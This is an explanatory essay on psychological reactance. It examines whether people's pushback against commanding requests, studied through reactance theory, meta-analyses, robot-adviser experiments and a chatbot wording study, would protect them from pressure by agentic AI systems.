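# Human reactance to requests from agentic AI: how far it protects people and whether it lasts

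## What reactance is and how strong it is

Psychological reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that a person feels is being threatened or taken away. The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory in a 1966 book, and researchers have since used it to explain why health campaigns sometimes increase the habit they are meant to reduce, and why a ban can make the banned thing more attractive. An everyday example is someone who was about to wash the dishes but no longer wants to as soon as a flatmate orders it.

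Most of the evidence on reactance comes from studies of leaflets, therapists and notes passed between students. It is relevant to AI because many AI systems are now agentic, meaning that they pursue a goal over several steps and can make requests or act by themselves. Such a system might press its user to share data, approve a purchase or keep talking. If people reliably push back under pressure, they have a protection that doesn't depend on regulation or technical fixes. How well it protects them depends on what triggers reactance and how much it changes what they do.

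### Brehm's theory, step by step

In *Don't Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter on reactance theory, Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) describe four components of reactance in sequence. The first is a freedom, which in Brehm's sense is a belief about what one may do, feel or think. A person holds a freedom only if she knows the option exists and feels able to take it. Reynolds-Tylus (2019) explains in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* that nobody can threaten a freedom the person does not perceive, so losing it arouses no reactance. This matters more for software than for posters. For example, a traveller who never learns that a booking assistant passed over a cheaper flight will not resent losing that choice.

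Something must then threaten the freedom by making it harder to exercise. Advice, pressure and persuasion can threaten a freedom, whereas a ban eliminates it. The threat depends on the person's perception and need not be hostile. Even a favour can threaten freedom if the recipient feels pressed to return it.

The threat arouses reactance, a motivational state. Brehm meant that it both energises people and directs them towards regaining the threatened freedom.

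The last step is restoration. People can restore the freedom directly by refusing, or by doing the opposite of what was urged, which researchers call the boomerang effect. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which underage American students drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. When direct restoration is impossible or would have bad consequences, people can restore the freedom indirectly by coming to like the forbidden option more, watching others enjoy it, denying that any threat exists, or derogating the source as biased or incompetent. Derogation takes little effort and can leave behaviour unchanged, as when a user calls a chatbot stupid and then does what it asked.

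Brehm expected reactance to grow with the importance of the freedom and the severity of the threat. It also varies by topic. *The Impact of Behavioral Topic on Psychological Reactance*, an experiment with 765 people, found that messages about college drinking and messages about sexually transmitted disease aroused different amounts of reactance. Rosenberg and colleagues add that people react more strongly when they perceive an intent to persuade, or when the source has power over them or speaks as an authority, and less strongly when the source resembles them, as a peer does. The effect of perceived intent is one reason it may matter whether a machine seems to have aims of its own.

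People also differ in trait reactance, their lasting tendency to feel reactance, as opposed to the momentary state. In a 2024 study of messages about COVID-19 vaccination, calling the vaccine mandatory instead of voluntary raised state reactance only among people who scored high on the trait. Some psychologists doubt that the trait scales measure much beyond general bad feeling, and the scales explain little of how people respond to a particular message.

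Reactance may not protect vulnerable people. Rosenberg and Siegel reported in 2021 that a controlling message aroused the most reactance in participants who felt safe and certain beforehand. Among participants who felt uncertain, it aroused no more reactance than a supportive message did. People often turn to an adviser, human or artificial, because they are uncertain.

### An order to hold one's own opinion

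In *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, Sensenig and Brehm (1968) separated the manner of a request from its content. They recruited 99 female students at Duke University and tested them in pairs. Each student first rated her agreement with fifteen opinion statements on 31-point scales. The experimenter then told them that they would both write short essays on five of the issues. They would have to argue the same side on at least the first issue, and a draw would decide which of them chose that side. The draw was rigged so that both slips gave the choice to the other student, and the experimenter supplied the notes that seemed to come from the other student.

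The first issue was whether federal aid to church-run schools should end. Each student's note assigned her the side she already favoured, so she could object only to how her partner put it. A third of the students got a polite note: "I'd prefer to agree with this if it's all right with you" (or "disagree", for students on the other side). The rest got an order: "I've decided we will both agree with this." Half of the students who got the order expected no more notes, and the other half expected one before each of the five essays. Everyone rated the issue again before writing.

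Students with the polite note moved 1.37 points further towards their original side. Those who got a single order moved 0.27 points away from it, but the difference between these two groups could easily be chance. Those who expected orders on all five essays moved 4.17 points away, which was well beyond chance. The share of students who shifted away from their earlier opinion was 30% after the polite note, 43% after the single order and 63% when they expected more orders. Students in all three groups rated the supposed note-writer about equally likable and competent, so simply disliking the writer does not explain the shift. Responses varied far more among students who expected five orders than in the other groups, and more than a third of the students expecting five orders did not shift away.

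The evidence for this result is mixed. Eyres's 1974 master's thesis, *The Effect of Implied Threats to Behavioural Freedoms*, used the same design in two experiments, and its principal analysis did not support the claim that implied threats drive attitudes away from the assigned side. Brehm and Sensenig had themselves tried an earlier version in 1966, in which a fictitious partner sent notes about which of two sets of pictures to choose. The prospect of further notes made no significant difference, but a direct order did. According to *Psychological Reactance*, an online textbook chapter from Psych Web, nearly 70% of participants went along with a suggestion and fewer than 40% with a directive.

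A gap of thirty percentage points is very large, but the setting made a large gap more likely. Participants had little reason to prefer one set of pictures to the other, and defiance had no consequences for them. Ordinary messages contain reasons, often come from experts and often concern matters people do not care much about. Sensenig and Brehm expected that under those conditions reactance would weaken influence more often than reverse it. Later evidence fits that expectation better than it fits a thirty-point gap.

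### Measuring the feeling

Neither experiment measured reactance. Brehm thought it couldn't be measured directly, and for decades researchers inferred it from its supposed effects. This was close to circular, and Reynolds-Tylus complains that it became common to cite reactance as the cause whenever a persuasive message failed.

In 2005, Dillard and Shen compared four accounts of what reactance consists of: critical thoughts alone, anger alone, anger and thoughts with separate effects, or a blend of the two whose effects can't be separated. They tested these accounts in two studies, using messages that urged students to floss in one and to drink less in the other. The blend fit best. In both studies, a combined index of anger and negative thoughts fully accounted for the threat's effect on attitudes and intentions. Once the statistical model included the index, the threat had no detectable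 remaining effect.

The measure has two parts. Participants rate from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them. They also write down whatever went through their minds while reading. Trained coders split this text into single thoughts, discard expressions of feeling and anything irrelevant to the message, and count the remaining negative thoughts. Participants answer a separate set of questions about whether the message threatened their freedom, with items such as "The message tried to make a decision for me."

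The separate questions about threat are necessary because messages annoy people for many reasons, including bad grammar and ugly fonts, and only anger that follows a perceived threat counts as reactance. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) tested this order in a web experiment with 955 participants and found that threat followed by reactance fitted the data better than the logical alternatives.

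All of this relies on self-report, which is its weakness. The index captures only what people notice in themselves, remember a minute later and are willing to write down. Written thoughts are also often ambiguous. A coder who reads "Is this claim true?" has to guess whether the participant was hostile or curious. Some researchers now let participants classify their own thoughts, or drop the written part and use rating scales, but Reynolds-Tylus found no systematic evidence in 2019 that either method is as valid as the original method. Others have measured heart rate, which rises immediately when a person's own freedom is directly threatened, but only after a delay when the person watches someone else's freedom being threatened.

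A low score on the questionnaire can mean either that nobody applied pressure or that somebody applied it so smoothly that the reader didn't feel it. Since the questionnaire can't be used to distinguish these cases, a low score is hard to interpret when judging how far reactance protects people.

### Other reasons for saying no

People refuse requests for many reasons unrelated to freedom. In *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015) sort the motives into three groups: threat to freedom, reluctance to change and concern about deception.

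Suppose an AI assistant tells three people that they must move their savings to a new account, and all three decline. Anna resents being told that she must. Ben has banked at the same place for twenty years and is uneasy about moving. Carla suspects that the company behind the assistant earns a commission. The refusals look identical from the outside, but gentler wording might win Anna over and would do little for Ben. Proof that there is no commission would reassure Carla but leave Anna as irritated as before.

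Reluctance to change, which is Ben's motive, comes from people's attachment to what they already have or believe and from the loss of control that change brings. It is strongest for beliefs closely tied to a person's sense of self. Fransen and colleagues expect reluctant people to remind themselves of the reasons for their current view, look for others who share it, or give less weight to facts against it.

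Concern about deception is the wish not to be fooled. It draws on persuasion knowledge, the understanding of persuaders' tactics that people use to spot and resist them. People acquire this knowledge with age and exposure to marketing, and after one deceptive advertisement they become more sceptical even of unrelated advertisers. Learned caution is similar, and means relying less on a source after seeing it be wrong. Both can grow with experience. Reactance doesn't require evidence of error or deceit, since an accurate and honest order is enough to arouse it.

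The motives mix in practice. A warning that a message is meant to persuade can arouse both reactance and suspicion, and an angry person will often attack the source's honesty. Fransen and colleagues called their scheme preliminary and knew of no study that had tested the links between motives and ways of resisting. The distinction still matters when the source is an AI system, because familiarity might reduce irritation but not suspicion, or the reverse, and a study that records only refusals would not show which had happened.

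### The size of the effect

The best estimates of how strong reactance is come from two recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Both are about freedom-threatening language, meaning commanding wording such as "you must" or "you should not".

Li and Shi (2025), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, combined 146 effects from 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. They report correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Commanding language raised anger (r = .21) and negative thoughts (r = .17) compared with milder wording. More anger went with less persuasion (r = –.23), as did more negative thoughts (r = –.18). The effect of commanding language depended on the medium and on whether the behaviour was a repeated one. Whether a message stressed the gains from acting or the losses from not acting made no significant difference to reactance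 (r between –.01 and –.03). People seem to react specifically to being commanded, not to just any change in how a message is worded.

These effects are modest. A correlation of .21 means that wording accounts for about 4% of the variation in anger. Roughly 60 in 100 readers of the commanding version fall in the angrier half of all readers, compared with about 40 in 100 readers of the mild one.

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants, and examined the links from wording to perceived threat, from threat to reactance, and from reactance to persuasion. The findings broadly agree with the theory, though results varied widely between studies, and sample type, age and gender accounted for some of the variation. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), an article about the work on the news site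 PsyPost, describes a strong link between perceived threat and reactance but a relatively weak one between reactance and persuasion. The number of threatening features in a message, such as imperatives, absolute claims and exclamation marks, did not predict how threatened people felt. Studies that measured only anger and studies that measured only negative thoughts gave similar results. The two meta-analyses draw on the same literature and probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if their data were independent.

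Multiplying the two links that Li and Shi report for anger gives a rough estimate of how many people would change what they do. If anger were the only path from wording to persuasion, commanding language would lower persuasion by about .21 × .23 = .05 in correlation terms. A common way to interpret small correlations is to assume that half of all people comply overall and split the difference evenly around that half. About 52 people in 100 would then comply with a mildly worded request and about 48 in 100 with a commanding one.

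The sum rests on several assumptions, and some are doubtful:

- Anger is the only path. Negative thoughts give a similar product of .17 × .18 = .03. Adding it brings the total to .08, or 54 people against 46, but anger and negative thoughts overlap so much that the addition counts some of the effect twice. Commands can also be clearer than hints, which would push compliance the other way.
- Anger causes the loss of persuasion. Wording was under the experimenters' control, but anger was not. Someone who already disliked the advice may get angry and also decline it, without the one producing the other. To that extent the true effect is smaller.
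- The relations are roughly linear, and it is fair to multiply averages taken from partly different sets of studies.
- Half of the people comply overall, with equal numbers reading each version. Where nearly everyone or nearly no one complies, the same correlation means a smaller gap.
- Persuasion in these studies stands in for compliance, meaning doing what was asked. Much of the literature measures attitudes and intentions instead.

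The estimate therefore illustrates scale, and because the studies differ so much, particular settings could be well above or below it. Even if both links were twice as strong as Li and Shi found, the result would be about 60 against 40.

An effect of this size should matter to a health agency that addresses millions of people, because a badly chosen verb could lose it four or five in every hundred. But the effect seems to give people little protection, since 48 of the 52 people who would have gone along with a polite request still go along with the command.

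### What a dependable safeguard would need

Before anybody relies on reactance to protect people from an AI system that presses them, four conditions would have to hold.

1. People notice the pressure. Reactance starts with a perceived threat, and persuaders know many ways to keep the perception from forming. Rosenberg and colleagues list ten techniques for lowering reactance, among them soft wording, stories, a choice of ways to comply, and a closing line that hands the choice back. They had vaccination campaigns in mind, but the techniques work on the listener's perception and do not depend on the speaker's motives.

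2. The feeling changes what people do. Anger that ends in a bad review of the source, or in nothing at all, protects nobody. There is some evidence of real behaviour: Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes a 1976 field experiment in which Pennebaker and Sanders hung signs in campus restrooms and found much less graffiti two weeks later under "Please don't write on these walls" than under a sign that forbade it "under any circumstances". Nobody asked the writers how they felt, however, just as many of the studies that ask about feelings never observe behaviour.

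3. It survives repetition. An agentic system can ask every day, and the theory allows for several outcomes. People whose attempts to restore a freedom keep failing may give up, a state known as learned helplessness. They may spend their irritation on one message and have less left for the next, which researchers call the decoy effect and which a persuader could arrange on purpose. Or the first threat may leave them more sensitive to the second, in what Siegel and Rosenberg call a reactive spiral. The spiral would be the best news for a safeguard. The idea goes back to work by Robert Wicklund in 1974, but researchers long left it untested, and the first empirical test, *The reactive spiral*, had only 130 participants.

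4. It falls more on harmful requests than on good ones. Nothing in Brehm's theory refers to the merit of what is being urged. The messages in the experiments mostly gave good advice, such as to floss or to drink less, and Fransen and colleagues note that people feel a threat to their freedom even when a message serves their own interest. Persuaders can also steer the response. An anti-smoking campaign in Florida portrayed cigarettes as manipulative, which made not smoking the act of defiance. That campaign served its audience's health, but anyone who can persuade people that a third party is trying to control them could use the same method, including against a doctor's advice or a safety warning.

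## Robots that look more or less like agents

People show more reactance when they think another person intends to persuade them. If the same is true with machines, reactance should increase with a system's perceived agency, meaning how far a person sees it as having aims and acting on them. People would then be better protected against the systems that look most capable of pressuring them. Researchers, many of them at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, began testing this on robots more than a decade before chatbots became common. The robot that looked more like an agent aroused more reactance in some experiments and less in others.

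### Computers as social actors

Most of this work starts from an idea called Computers Are Social Actors, which goes back to Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass in the 1990s. They argued that people automatically apply to computers the habits they have with other people, without believing that the computer is a person. Social cues, such as a face, a voice or well-timed praise, trigger these habits. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) separates these automatic responses from anthropomorphism, which means intentionally attributing human qualities to something that isn't human. Thanking a cash machine without thinking is a social response, while deciding that the machine is fond of you is anthropomorphism.

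A command threatens freedom because it seems to come from someone trying to get their way. If social cues lead people to treat a machine like a person, the same command should feel more threatening and provoke more reactance from a talking robot than from a printed label, and each added cue should strengthen the effect.

But the idea supports the opposite prediction equally well, so it doesn't settle whether social cues increase or reduce reactance. People put up with more from those they like, and a friendly face makes a machine more likeable. If people treat robots the way they treat each other, they should put up with more from a likeable robot too.

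The theory is only partly right. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 162 studies in which people dealt with either an artificial partner or a human who performed equally well. People relied on artificial partners, disclosed personal information to them and felt in control of events about as much as they did with humans. They attributed considerably less agency to artificial partners, though, and treated them less generously. The reviewers found enough studies to pool results for 23 responses, but reactance was not one of them.

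The same review describes a rival account, the Threshold Model of Social Influence. In this model, people's automatic reactions are the same towards machines and humans, but their deliberate reactions are stronger when they believe they are dealing with a human. Reactance mixes anger with negative thoughts, and at least the thoughts are partly deliberate. If this model is right, people would push back somewhat less against a robot than against a person who used the same words.

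### The Eindhoven experiments

*The Dominant Robot* (Roubroeks, Ham and Midden, 2010) tested whether a robot can arouse reactance. Participants programmed a washing machine while a robot gave them advice. The researchers varied how threatening the wording was and whether the robot's stated goal agreed with the participant's. Threatening advice aroused more reactance than mild advice, and anger was greatest when the robot gave threatening advice and expressed a conflicting goal. The effect of the goal bears on agency because a robot's goal can only clash with a person's own if that person treats the robot as having one.

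The same three researchers published a follow-up online experiment in 2011. People read advice on saving energy when using a washing machine. One group saw only the text, another also saw a still picture of a robot, and a third also saw a short film clip of the same robot. Text alone aroused the least reactance. Controlling language also raised reactance, as it does in health leaflets.

This is the clearest support for the prediction, because the advice stayed the same while the apparent adviser changed. However, the difference was between text and either form of robot, and a photograph was enough to produce it. That fits a single jump from no visible adviser to a visible one at least as well as a steady rise with each added cue.

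A later Eindhoven group, centred on Aimi Ghazali and including Jaap Ham from the earlier team, used a physical robot instead of pictures. *The Influence of Social Cues and Controlling Language* (2017) found that people saw the robot with the most social cues as the most expert adviser but trusted a text-only adviser most. This was an early sign that adding cues can improve one judgement of a machine without improving another.

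The group then measured reactance in *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018), which compared three advisers: an artificial adviser without a robot body, a robot with minimal cues (speech, a human-like face and blinking eyes) and a robot with enhanced cues (head movements, facial expressions and emotional intonation). People showed more reactance when the adviser had more cues, consistent with the 2011 result, and the effect was stronger among those who felt involved in the task.

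*Poker Face Influence* (2018) reports a closely related experiment with a decision-making game, in which the advice came as text, from a robot with minimal cues, or from the same robot with enhanced cues. The robot with enhanced cues again aroused more reactance than the one with minimal cues. Text also aroused more reactance than the robot with minimal cues, whereas in the online experiment it had aroused less.

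*Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction* varied the kind of social expression a robot showed while keeping the amount roughly constant. Seventy-two people played a game in which they made a drink for an alien, with a robot advising them. For half of them, the robot had upturned eyebrows and lips, which people tend to trust in human faces. For the other half, its eyebrows and lips turned down. The robot gave orders such as "You are obliged to pick the third design." The robot with upturned features aroused less reactance and more trust, and was more persuasive.

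The group's next result went against the original prediction. *Assessing the effect of persuasive robots interactive social cues* (2019) describes an experiment in which 21 people each met three robots. One moved its head and gave praise at random, another copied the participant's head movements, and the third copied head movements and also gave praise at the right moments. The third robot, the most agent-like by the usual count of social cues, aroused the least reactance, with an average of 1.57 compared with 1.98 for the random robot. People also liked it best.

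### Why the results conflict

The most plausible explanation is that the experiments used "social cues" to mean different things. In 2018 the enhanced robot had more expressive features, such as facial expressions and a livelier voice. In 2019 even the least social robot moved its head and praised people, and the versions differed in whether the robot responded to the person in front of it. Neither random praise nor mimicry without praise was enough to lower reactance. Random praise did seem to raise trust, however, so people can apparently trust a robot more without resisting its advice any less.

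People may see a lively face as a performance when it does not respond to anyone, but take a responsive face as a sign that the robot is paying attention. That would explain why the two kinds of cue had opposite effects, but it remains a guess because no experiment in the series varied both independently.

The task and the wording differed too. The online participants read household advice they were free to ignore. The drink game had one right answer at each step, and the experimenter told players that the robot was on their team. A firm instruction can help in such a game, which may be why the group found in 2017 that forceful language from a robot increased compliance and reduced reactance, the opposite of what commanding language does in health messages. Because of that finding, the group used direct orders in the face experiment. An order in a game could seem curt as text but sounds like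 a teammate's when a robot speaks it.

The effect was stronger among involved participants, which suggests that reactance also depends on how much people care about the choice. Someone who doesn't care which drink the alien gets has little freedom to defend. Experiments with trivial choices could therefore understate how strongly people react when a machine pressures them about something important.

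Chance probably explains some of the conflict. *Poker Face Influence* reports, from an exploratory analysis, that people felt less reactance towards a robot of the opposite gender, while the face experiment found that they felt more. Both studies came from the same group in the same year and used the same model of robot. The reversal could have a real cause, but with samples this small, the simpler explanation is that at least one of the effects isn't real.

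The reactance scores may also include a good deal of plain dislike. In the face experiment, liking for the robot statistically accounted for the whole effect of the face on reactance, and a drooping mouth does not remove anyone's options. A scowling face may also make an order seem more domineering, and so more of a threat. But the 2019 robot was both the best liked and the least resisted, so the finding that responsive cues lower reactance may mean little more than that people are less annoyed by robots they like.

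The group's more recent work gives no simple rule either. In *Social Robots as Decision-Making Companions*, Ghazali, Hafizalshah and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people half an hour with a robot adviser and varied how commanding its language was and whether it praised them. People responded positively to all the combinations. The researchers recommend commanding language for clarity, with praise to soften the tone. They want to help people who find decisions stressful, but a sales robot could use the same approach.

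### What people felt and what they did

The 2019 robots aroused different amounts of reactance, but how often people complied did not detectably differ. The face experiment shows a similar gap between individual players' reactance and their behavior. Each player started with 20 credits, paid one credit for a choice or two when asking the robot for help, and won four for a correct choice. Asking therefore paid off only if the robot's advice raised the chance of being right by more than 25 percentage points, which makes the game a fair test of whether people would rely on the robot when its help cost them credits. Players learned the right answers only after the game, so they could not grow cautious from seeing the robot make mistakes. Reactance strongly predicted how trustworthy players said the robot was, but not whether they asked for its help.

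These null results are good evidence against a large protective effect of reactance but almost no evidence against a small one, because the experiments had too few people to detect it. With 21 people who each meet every robot, a comparison between two robots has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.64 of a standard deviation, which is fairly large. Research on health messages suggests a much smaller effect, a gap of about four people in 100 between mild and commanding requests. If each person made a single yes-or-no choice, an experiment would need about 2,450 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting that gap. Repeated choices by the same person would reduce that number, but not to 21 or 72.

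Krpan and Dolan found a similar pattern outside robotics, in three studies of messages about COVID-19 that included commands like "You must stay at home!" People found the commands threatening and felt angry about them. The commands affected people's intentions, but Krpan and Dolan found no evidence of reactance in what people actually did.

The main counter-evidence comes from Roubroeks and colleagues (2010), who found that threatening advice from their robot led to more restoration, and that reactance accounted for part of that link. So a machine's orders can trigger the whole sequence that Brehm described. But restoration includes merely thinking less of the adviser, so more restoration doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people followed the advice.

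Two other Eindhoven studies measured behaviour directly and were designed to test persuasion rather than resistance. *A persuasive robot to stimulate energy conservation* reports two experiments in which people did washing tasks on a simulated machine. Social feedback from a robot influenced their energy use more than factual feedback did.

In *The Illusion of Agency*, Midden and Ham (2012) then asked whether this influence depended on how much agency people saw in the robot. They introduced it as an avatar whose feedback a human controlled, an autonomous robot that controlled its own feedback, or a robot whose feedback was random. In each case the robot could make remarks such as "Your energy consumption is too high". Participants used less energy with the robot than with factual feedback, and the way it was introduced made no difference, although they rated the random robot lowest on agency.

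People went along with the random robot even though they had reason to think its remarks were meaningless. If perceived agency strongly reduced persuasion, this robot should have had the most influence, and if agency were the source of a robot's influence, it should have had the least. Both effects may exist and cancel out, with a more agent-like robot persuading better but also annoying people more, and energy use alone could not reveal that. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping that people will resist machines that seem to have a will of their own.

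### Agency without orders

In most of these experiments, the robot's apparent agency varied together with how it gave advice. Two more recent projects partly separate the two.

Pauketat and colleagues changed how much agency people perceived in an AI by changing only its description. In four experiments, 2,702 people in the United States read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant. In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals. For example, it stopped its calculations to read about wind when a breeze cooled the room. In the other version, it stayed off until someone turned it on. Some participants read that Corion was or wasn't sentient, meaning able to sense and feel, either instead of reading about its autonomy or in addition to it.

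In the first experiment, the description of autonomy raised perceived autonomy from about 12 to 75 on a 100-point scale, but it raised people's tendency to see AI as harmful by only 0.28 of a standard deviation. If one picked a reader of each version at random, the reader of the autonomous version would see more harm in AI about 58 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, the figure was about 53. The effect on perceived harm is small but probably real, since it appeared in all three experiments that tested it.

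Sentience had less consistent effects. It raised perceived harm in one of the three experiments that tested it and had no detectable effect in the other two. It increased support for banning advanced AI in one experiment, decreased it in the next and had no detectable effect in the last. Autonomy never changed support for bans, even though people who saw more harm in AI were clearly more likely to favour them. Autonomy did make people more willing to say that AI systems deserve respect and fair treatment, so seeing a machine as an agent does not simply turn people against it.

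These are judgements about AI in general, such as whether it may harm future generations, and Corion never asked the reader for anything. A person can consider AI dangerous without feeling that anyone is limiting her choices, and that worry is closer to distrust than to reactance. The experiments therefore support a modest link between perceived agency and wariness, but they do not test whether people resist a request more strongly when it comes from an autonomous system.

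Sumi and Osawa (2026), in *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents*, tested wordless requests from virtual animals. Sixteen students wore mixed-reality headsets, which show virtual figures in the real room, and met a virtual dog, cat and horse. The animals tried to get them to throw away trash, put out food or stop using a phone. They looked at the student, made sounds, walked to the relevant object and seemed sad or needy. In a comparison condition, a dog only barked.

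Students easily understood what the expressive animals wanted. For each of these animals, 14 to 16 of the 16 students thought that it wanted them to throw away the trash, compared with only three for the barking dog. Nobody fed the barking dog, while eight to ten students fed each of the others. Yet average resistance stayed between 1.81 and 2.88 on a 7-point scale for every animal and task, with no significant differences. Discomfort was also low throughout.

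Students saw far more purpose in some animals than in others, complied more with those animals and reported no more resistance to them. This suggests that seeing purpose in a machine is not enough to cause reactance, at least when the machine makes appeals instead of giving orders. Sumi and Osawa connect this with research on weak robots, which get help by seeming unable to manage alone. Because a needy robot leaves the decision to the person, or appears to, people may not see it as a threat to their freedom.

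The evidence is thin, however. The researchers measured reactance with a single question, and 16 students are too few to rule out moderate differences. The request was also mild, since hardly anyone minds a virtual dog asking for food. The finding would be more worrying if it also held for a machine that seemed needy and asked for money.

### From robots to conversational agents

Across these experiments, more perceived agency did not reliably bring more reactance. It did in the online study with pictures and for the more expressive robots of 2018, but not in 2019 or with the virtual animals. Threatening wording, a goal that conflicts with the user's and an unpleasant manner are each at least as plausible an explanation for the reactance as perceived agency. An agentic system that avoided all three might arouse little reactance, even from users fully aware that it had aims.

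These findings may not apply directly to present-day chatbots and AI assistants. In the older experiments, text was the condition with the least agency, a bare message that adding a robot could make more social. Today people hold long text conversations with systems that answer whatever they write, and some also carry out tasks. Adding a picture to such a system might do very little, because the conversation already supplies most of the social cues.

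The robots had hardly any autonomy. An experimenter in another room controlled the sequence of the robot's advice in the face experiment, and experimenters triggered the virtual animals' movements. Participants responded to an agent-like appearance for an hour or less, while making choices with few consequences, and these social responses may weaken once a technology is no longer new. Participants could keep their freedom by refusing, because none of these machines could go ahead anyway, as an AI agent with access to a person's email or bank account might. They also never had to notice an action that a machine had taken without asking.

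If we extrapolate to chatbots anyway, the 2019 experiment is the closest match, because chatbots are best at responding to the user. It suggests that people would show less reactance to a chatbot than to a robot that recites its lines. But this evidence comes from 21 people and a robot that copied their head movements, so even a small experiment with real chatbots should count for more.

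## A chatbot that commands and a chatbot that suggests

Faces, voices, tasks and wording all varied across the robot experiments, so it is hard to tell what people were reacting to. Wording is easier to isolate with a chatbot. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) had one chatbot give much the same advice in three styles, and the style clearly affected how pushed people felt.

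### One correction in three styles

The 158 participants lived in the United States and talked to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Before each conversation, they read a scenario and imagined themselves as the person in it. In one scenario, the person has high blood pressure from an unhealthy diet and has decided to eat better, but plans a fast-food dinner. Other scenarios dealt with sleep, spending, air travel, saving water and voting. The chatbot asked what the participant planned to do, the participant typed an answer, and the chatbot ended the conversation with one or two sentences of correction. Each participant had two conversations, one about a choice that mostly affected the person in the scenario and one about a choice that affected society.

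About a third of the participants got each of the three chatbot styles. The direct chatbot responded to a plan to eat a burger, fries and Coke with "You should not eat a burger, fries, and coke" and listed what to eat instead. The polite chatbot asked, "Have you considered perhaps opting for a meal rich in fresh fruits", and went on to vegetables and whole grains. The third chatbot feigned slips of the tongue, making a criticism ("so you're planning to skip all those healthy... options") and then taking it back ("Sorry, what I meant is perhaps you could try a veggie-packed wrap"). Cox and colleagues borrowed this style from rhetoric, where a speaker pretends to let a frank opinion slip and then withdraws it, so that the listener hears the opinion without receiving an order.

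Participants rated each reply on scales from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The averages were:

| | Direct | Polite | Feigned slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

The polite chatbot made people feel the least angry and the least threatened, as reactance theory predicts, and they found it the most persuasive. The direct and polite styles differed by 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations on all three measures. For anger, that difference is equivalent to a correlation of about .33, compared with .21 for commanding language in the pooled studies of human messages.

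Every average is below 4, though, the middle of the scale. The typical participant disagreed that even the direct chatbot had threatened her freedom, so the experiment compares mild irritation at the direct chatbot with hardly any at the polite one. She also disagreed, less firmly, that the polite chatbot was persuasive.

The slips are the most informative of the three styles because they ended in the same kind of gentle suggestion as the polite replies, yet people found them about as threatening as the commands. Soft words therefore don't always lower reactance. The chatbot had already shown the participant its disapproval before it made the suggestion. *Receptive to an authoritative voice?*, a study of patronising language in nutrition advice, similarly argues that the more strongly people perceive an intention to correct them, the more threatened they are likely to feel.

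### What people said they would do

Cox and colleagues also asked participants to describe, in their own words, how the reply affected their plan. One of the researchers sorted the 316 answers without knowing which style each person had seen. After the direct reply, 11% of answers described switching to the recommended behaviour, compared with 33% after the polite reply and 22% after the slips. The share reporting no effect was 52% after the direct reply, 27% after the polite reply and 40% after the slips.

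The gap of 22 percentage points is several times larger than the four points we expected from the research on health messages. Several features of the experiment probably inflate it. Participants were describing what they would do in somebody else's situation, and giving up an imaginary burger requires no sacrifice. The styles also differed in more than tone. The direct chatbot was told that it need not give reasons, while the other two were free to do so, and the polite reply about the burger added that a healthier meal could be "delightful and nourishing". Hearing a reason may therefore explain some of the gap. Cox and colleagues answer that participants commented on the style and not on the content. This is some evidence that style mattered, but people are not very good at telling what influenced them, and one participant did complain that the direct replies were "a bit brief".

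The statistics also need a small correction, because the analysis seems to treat the 316 ratings as coming from 316 people when each person gave two. The differences between the direct and polite styles are large enough to remain after this correction, but the slips' advantage over the direct style in persuasiveness might not be.

The experiment also can't show how often a chatbot's commands backfire, because it lacked a group that received no correction. Without one, a command that has no effect can't be distinguished from one that pushes people the other way. *Reactance, Restoration, and Cognitive Structure*, an experiment on recycling with 143 people, included a group that got no message, and people who got the commanding message were less favourable to recycling than that group. For the chatbot, the evidence of backfiring comes from what participants wrote. One wanted to watch television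 "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". Another said they would have gone out to vote after the direct message, but only because it was a useful reminder.

People also found the polite chatbot boring. They called it bland and monotone, one thought its reply sounded pre-written, and another said they would "probably just forget about it". A few wanted it to be firmer. Cox and colleagues treat this as a problem for designers, because bored users may stop paying attention or leave. Boredom could also protect people a little, since a forgettable request is easy to ignore. But the polite chatbot still changed the most plans in a single short exchange, and the experiment was too brief to show whether boredom would erode that advantage over time.

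### Handing the choice back

People used techniques to soften requests long before chatbots. The best-known in this literature is to ask for something, such as change for the bus, and then add "but you are free to accept or refuse." According to reactance theory, the phrase works because it restores the listener's threatened freedom by stating it, so she no longer has to refuse to show that she can.

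A rival explanation is that the phrase is courteous and people repay courtesy. *Testing the reactance vs. the reciprocity of politeness explanations* (Carpenter and Pascual, 2016) compared the phrase with a direct request and an ordinary polite one. In an online survey of 131 Americans, people perceived less threat with the phrase than with either alternative. In a field study of 840 people in France, Norway and the United States, the phrase also produced more compliance than either. If courtesy were all that mattered, the ordinary polite request should have done about as well. But the two results come from different people, so they don't show that the lower threat caused the higher compliance.

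How well the phrase works is much less certain than its reputation suggests. Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis covered 42 studies and about 22,000 people. In *Get What You Want from People*, VICE told readers that the phrase might make most other persuasion techniques unnecessary. The popular claim that it doubles the chance of a yes appears in *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*.

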